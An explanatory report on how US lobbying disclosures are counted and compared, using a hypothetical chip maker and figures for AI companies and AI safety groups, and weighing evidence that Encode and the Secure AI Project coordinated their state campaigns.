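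Lobbying firms report income instead of expenses, so they don't choose a method. A 501(c)(4) cannot use Method B, which is for charities. It can use Method C if it already calculates its lobbying under section 162(e), and otherwise has to use Method A.

The tax-law methods are broader because Congress wrote their definitions for other purposes. Section 162(e) stops businesses from deducting the cost of lobbying, and they could easily get around it if they could still deduct spending on lobbying state legislators or on advertisements against a bill. Section 6033(b)(8) helps the IRS enforce the limit on charities' lobbying, which also applies to state bills and appeals to the public. Method B is narrower than Method A in one respect, because it covers only attempts to influence legislation and so doesn't count a charity's meetings with officials about a proposed federal rule.

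An organization that chooses a tax-law method must use it for the whole calendar year. It cannot subtract its state or grassroots spending from the total, so readers can't tell how much went to federal lobbying.

### One company, two totals

Ridgeline Chips is a hypothetical chip maker that opposes an AI audit bill in Congress and a similar one in Sacramento. The table shows its costs for one quarter.

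| Expense | Cost | Method A | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house federal lobbyists | $170,000 | $170,000 | $170,000 |
| Washington lobbying firm | $70,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| State lobbyists' work on the federal strategy | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| State lobbyists' work in Sacramento | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| Television advertisements asking voters to call their senators | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
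| **Reported total** | | **$250,000** | **$770,000** |

Ridgeline's state lobbyists appear in both columns because some of their work was meant for use in federal lobbying. The guidance treats a similar case the same way.

The reported total for the same campaign is three times as large under Method C. If a safety group used Method A and Ridgeline used Method C, a reader who looked at both totals would be comparing the safety group's federal lobbying with almost everything Ridgeline did to influence legislation. If Ridgeline used Method A instead, the reader might conclude that it spent only $250,000 fighting AI audits and miss the television campaign.

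### Counting the same money twice

Ridgeline's lobbying firm files its own LD-2, which shows $70,000 in income from Ridgeline. The $250,000 that Ridgeline reports already includes that fee, so adding the two figures would count it twice.

The guidance requires organizations using Method A to include everything they pay outside lobbyists, even if those lobbyists file their own reports. When a client files an LD-2, its total is therefore the one to use. If a client has no lobbyists on staff and files nothing, as with Lakeside, the outside firms' reports are the only record, and the total is their sum.

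Published counts do not always seem to follow this rule. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. That was 23 percent more than in the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. But the second-quarter figures in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) add up to only $4.42 million: $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI.

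A similar gap appears in the third quarter. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), an Albanian news report from 24 Orë, put the three companies' total at nearly $6 million, about $1.5 million below POGO's count.

The most likely explanation for the gap is that POGO added the income of hired firms to the companies' own totals. The three companies would then have paid those firms about $1.7 million in the second quarter, or 38 percent of what they reported, which is plausible. POGO might also have included related organizations that file separately, but these would have to be large to account for the whole gap.

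If the lower figures are right, POGO overstated the companies' spending but understated its growth rate. Spending rose from $4.42 million to nearly $6 million, an increase of about a third rather than the 23 percent POGO reported.

The same thing may have happened with counts of Anthropic's spending in 2025. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reports that the company reached $1 million in the third quarter, whereas the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026) reports $1.18 million. Anthropic was using at least three outside firms at about that time, according to Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying. One of them, Aquia Group, reported $240,000 from Anthropic over four filings, the latest in January 2026, according to Congress.wiki's *Anthropic, PBC*. Three firms each reporting Aquia's average of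 $60,000 a filing would account for the $180,000 difference.

Counts of a large company's lobbying spending may also differ because some include its subsidiaries. Issue One (2025), a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, found that Meta spent $19.7 million in the first nine months of 2025 and Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $12.2 million. The Meta figure matches other counts, but the Alphabet figure is about $2.5 million higher than Google's annual total minus its fourth-quarter total. Issue One may have included other companies that Alphabet owns. Double counting of hired firms is a less likely explanation, because it would probably have raised Meta's total too.

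### What each side reports

The 2026 quarterly figures below come from The Next Web, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The Axios article also gives Anthropic's 2025 total. The 2025 totals for Meta, Google and Nvidia come from Bloomberg, as cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The figures for the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, come from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money.

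| Organization | Recent quarter | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million (Q3 2026) | $26.29 million |
| Google | $3.57 million (Q2 2026) | $13.10 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million (Q2 2026) | $3.1 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million (Q2 2026) | $4.9 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million (Q2 2026) | $2.99 million |
| Data Center Coalition | $360,000 (Q3 2025) | $608,000 in nine months |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | About $78,000 (2025 average) | $310,000 |
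| Encode | $50,000 (Q2 2025) | About $200,000 if every quarter was the same |

Anthropic used Method A for the first quarter of 2026, so the $1.56 million it reported leaves out state lobbying and appeals to the public. Readers comparing this figure with another organization's need to check which method that organization selected on its LD-2, because a company using Method C might report spending that a safety group using Method A would leave out.

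OpenAI's total for 2025 is the sum of four quarterly figures that Axios reported. It leaves out some lobbying by OpenAI's nonprofit, which filed separately. In the second quarter, the for-profit company reported $620,000 and the nonprofit $150,000, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). Adding the nonprofit's $150,000 brings OpenAI's 2025 spending to about $3.14 million, roughly the same as Anthropic's. A reader who searches for only one of OpenAI's two entities could be wrong about which company spent more.

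The AI developers' spending has grown much faster than Meta's. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Meta spent about $19 million in the first nine months of 2026, slightly less than in the same months of 2025.

### The $310,000 comparison

An appeal to AI safety donors puts the industry's federal lobbying in 2025 at more than $100 million, compared with $310,000 for the largest AI safety 501(c)(4), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The $310,000 is the sum of rounded amounts from four reports, so the true total could be about $20,000 higher or lower.

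Whether the Action Fund is the largest safety group depends on the measure. It probably spent more on federal lobbying than Encode, judging by Encode's reports for the one quarter shown in the table. It is less clearly the largest by budget, because Open Philanthropy's grant to ARI alone was worth $1.5 million a year, almost five times what the Action Fund spent on lobbying. Confirming that no safety group spent more on lobbying would require adding up the 2025 reports of ARI, the Alliance for Secure AI Action and the others, including reports that firms filed for groups that did not file themselves.

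The $100 million figure for the industry is even less comparable. It covers many companies, while the $310,000 covers a single group, and the industry total depends on what counts as AI lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, but the count also includes more than $1 million from the recording industry's trade association. Record labels have fought AI companies over copyright, so that money is not really AI industry lobbying.

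Counts of lobbyists have a similar problem, because someone who lobbies mainly on hospital payments and mentions AI once could count as much as a full-time AI lobbyist. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) describes one such count, a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, most of them for corporate interests.

Safety groups also spend money on work other than federal lobbying. Encode and the Secure AI Project spent nearly $50,000 in Nebraska in about ten weeks, as much as Encode reported for a quarter of federal lobbying in 2025. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, much of it for public campaigns and elections. Including this money would make the safety side look much better funded than a comparison based on one group's LD-2s, but the two sides would still not be equal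 because industry groups also spend heavily on elections.

### What the companies lobby for

An LD-2 gives one total for the quarter, with no breakdown by issue. In the second quarter of 2025, Meta lobbied on misinformation, radio spectrum, digital trade and children's online safety as well as AI. Amazon's subjects included satellites, music licensing and telehealth. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) described similarly wide agendas at all five of the largest technology companies. Some of that work would continue even if Congress were not considering any AI bills.

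Trackers have to guess how much of a filing's total to assign to each subject. Congress.wiki divides the amount evenly among the issues listed. If a company spends $1 million in a quarter and lists ten issues, the site counts $100,000 as AI lobbying, whether the company's lobbyists worked on AI for one afternoon or most of the quarter. The even split is only a convention, though counting the whole $1 million as AI lobbying would usually be worse.

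The totals for Anthropic and OpenAI are easier to interpret because nearly everything they lobby on involves AI. Even so, not all of that money goes toward lobbying for or against safety rules. Anthropic's report for the second quarter of 2026 covers AI legislation and standards, export controls and oversight, but also energy infrastructure, health care, jobs, and the Defense Department's purchasing and acceptable-use policies. The company was in a dispute with the Pentagon during the first months of the year over how the military could use its models, so some of its lobbying probably concerned its own contracts rather than rules for the industry.

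Spending on "the industry side" is also hard to add up because Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million to promote AI safeguards and lobbies Congress on AI safety standards. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, went too far when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", though the large sums on the industry side make his frustration understandable. POGO noted that some AI companies favor more oversight.

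Counting Anthropic's whole lobbying budget as safety lobbying would be just as misleading. A company can support transparency rules and still oppose an audit requirement, or support controls on chip exports partly because they hold back foreign competitors. Anthropic's LD-2 does not show how much of its lobbying was for safety. Its entry for the GUARD Act, which the Alliance for Secure AI Action also lobbied on, reads only "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence".

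### California spending and individual bills

In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, one of California's two best-known AI safety bills, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. A year later he signed the other, SB 53, a transparency law that Encode sponsored. It is impossible to calculate from the state's lobbying reports how much each bill's supporters and opponents spent.

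The reports don't show which side an organization took or how much it spent on each bill. Readers can find the positions in the Legislature's published bill analyses, which list supporters and opponents, but they can't find the amounts.

The best a reader can do is set a range. Suppose three organizations report lobbying on Mariposa's audit bill in the same quarter.

| Organization | Position | Total for the quarter | Bills listed | Possible spending on the audit bill |
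|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mariposa | For | $90,300 | 1 | $90,300 |
| An AI company | Against | $250,000 | 12 | Anything up to $250,000 |
| A business association | Against | $1.2 million | 150 | Anything up to $1.2 million |

The supporters spent $90,300. The opponents spent somewhere between almost nothing and $1.45 million. If the company and the association each split their spending evenly among bills, they would have spent about $20,800 and $8,000 on this one, which would make Mariposa the biggest spender by far. If the company instead put most of its effort into this bill, the opponents could easily have spent more than twice as much as Mariposa.

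A group that works on a single bill therefore reveals more about its strategy than a company or association that lists many bills. This is true of both safety groups and industry. A temporary industry coalition against one bill would reveal as much as Mariposa does, and Consumer Reports, which lobbies on many consumer issues, would reveal as little as the business association.

Advertising payments can narrow the range because California reports name the larger payees. If an AI company paid an agency $200,000 and the agency's only advertisements attacked the audit bill, most of that payment clearly went toward defeating it.

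An organization's position on a bill is not always clear. OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the company had not opposed SB 53, but OpenAI had asked Newsom to let developers meet the state's rules through federal or international agreements. Anyone adding up the money spent against SB 53 would have to decide whether to count that request as opposition.

### Who directs the lobbying

When a company lobbies under its own name, readers of its filings know whose interests its lobbyists represent. Anthropic's second-quarter report lists seven lobbyists, all of whom ultimately answer to the company's management. The report doesn't show which executive chose the priorities, but few readers need that to understand why the company is lobbying.

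Trade associations' filings are harder to interpret. The Data Center Coalition's spending rose from $125,000 in the second quarter of 2025 to $360,000 in the third. The totals do not show whether all its members wanted a bigger campaign or a few large ones pressed for it. Even a registration that names the active members does not have to rank them by influence.

Filings by safety nonprofits leave a similar question open. Encode's report shows that Encode lobbied, but outsiders have to look elsewhere for evidence of whether the decisions came from its staff, its board or a donor.

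In articles on Encode and the Secure AI Project, the Washington Examiner used state lobbying registrations to argue that the two groups were running "coordinated campaigns" for AI regulation in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. It also traced links between the groups and Democratic donors. The evidence is not equally good for two claims that readers could easily take from this: that the groups were really one operation, and that their donors were directing it.

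The claim that the groups **coordinate** has the strongest support. In Nebraska, they hired the same firm, Radcliffe, Gilbertson & Brady, within days of each other, and both worked to pass the same bill. The Washington Examiner reported that they also appeared to share a firm in Tennessee, where they run a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety. The Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* reports that the Secure AI Project helped Encode commission a poll on Utah's safety bill, HB 286. Sharing a lobbying firm could be a coincidence in a small state capital, but the joint poll and campaign required coordination.

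The registration dates are weaker evidence. Both groups registered in Nebraska days before a Republican legislator introduced the bill, and the Examiner presented similar timing in the other two states as part of a pattern. But all three legislatures start their sessions in January, so lobbyists for many causes register around then. The dates also don't show who acted first, since the groups could have persuaded legislators to introduce the bills, or legislators who already wanted such bills could have asked for help.

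The Secure AI Project's reply gives some support to the second story. A spokesman said that public backing for AI safeguards probably explained much of the "inbound interest" the group had from elected officials. Encode's co-executive director, Adam Billen, said that Encode had helped Utah policymakers craft policy. His statement is better evidence of Encode's involvement than any registration, but it doesn't show who approached whom.

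**Shared funding** is also well supported. The best evidence is in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's records, which show recommended support from Jaan Tallinn for both Encode and the Secure AI Project, of slightly over $500,000 each. The Examiner's articles are weaker evidence because they linked the two groups to different donors. They linked Encode to Pierre Omidyar's philanthropies and the Heising-Simons Foundation. They linked the Secure AI Project to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, mainly because some of its staff used to work at Open Philanthropy, which he funds. Two groups can have the same donor without discussing their work with that donor or with each other.

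**Control** would mean that one group, or a donor, could tell the other what to do. Neither article reports a shared board, an agreement giving one group power over the other, or a donor who chose the bills. Encode's $10,000 contribution to Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator who introduced HB 286, shows that it wanted to help a potential ally, but is not evidence that anyone outside Encode was making its decisions.

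The groups' replies mostly address the charge of partisanship, and they are reasonable answers to a headline about links to the Left. Both groups said they worked with Republicans and Democrats. Encode pointed to its support for the Take It Down Act, a law against sexual deepfakes that Senator Ted Cruz and the Trump administration backed. The Secure AI Project said 91 percent of voters in each party supported HB 286, though it had helped to commission polling on the bill. Neither group denied working with the other, and there was no obvious reason to, since advocates who want the same law often divide up the work, as companies do when they oppose one.

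The same tests give a different result in two industry cases. OpenAI funded the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, and lawyers working for the company reportedly set it up. American Resolve, the 501(c)(4) behind the Digital First Project, spent 86 percent of its money in 2023 on Targeted Victory, the consulting firm whose vice president had created it. Founding an organization and receiving most of its spending are much stronger evidence of control than hiring the same lobbyists, but proving who made each decision would require private records such as board minutes, contracts or emails.
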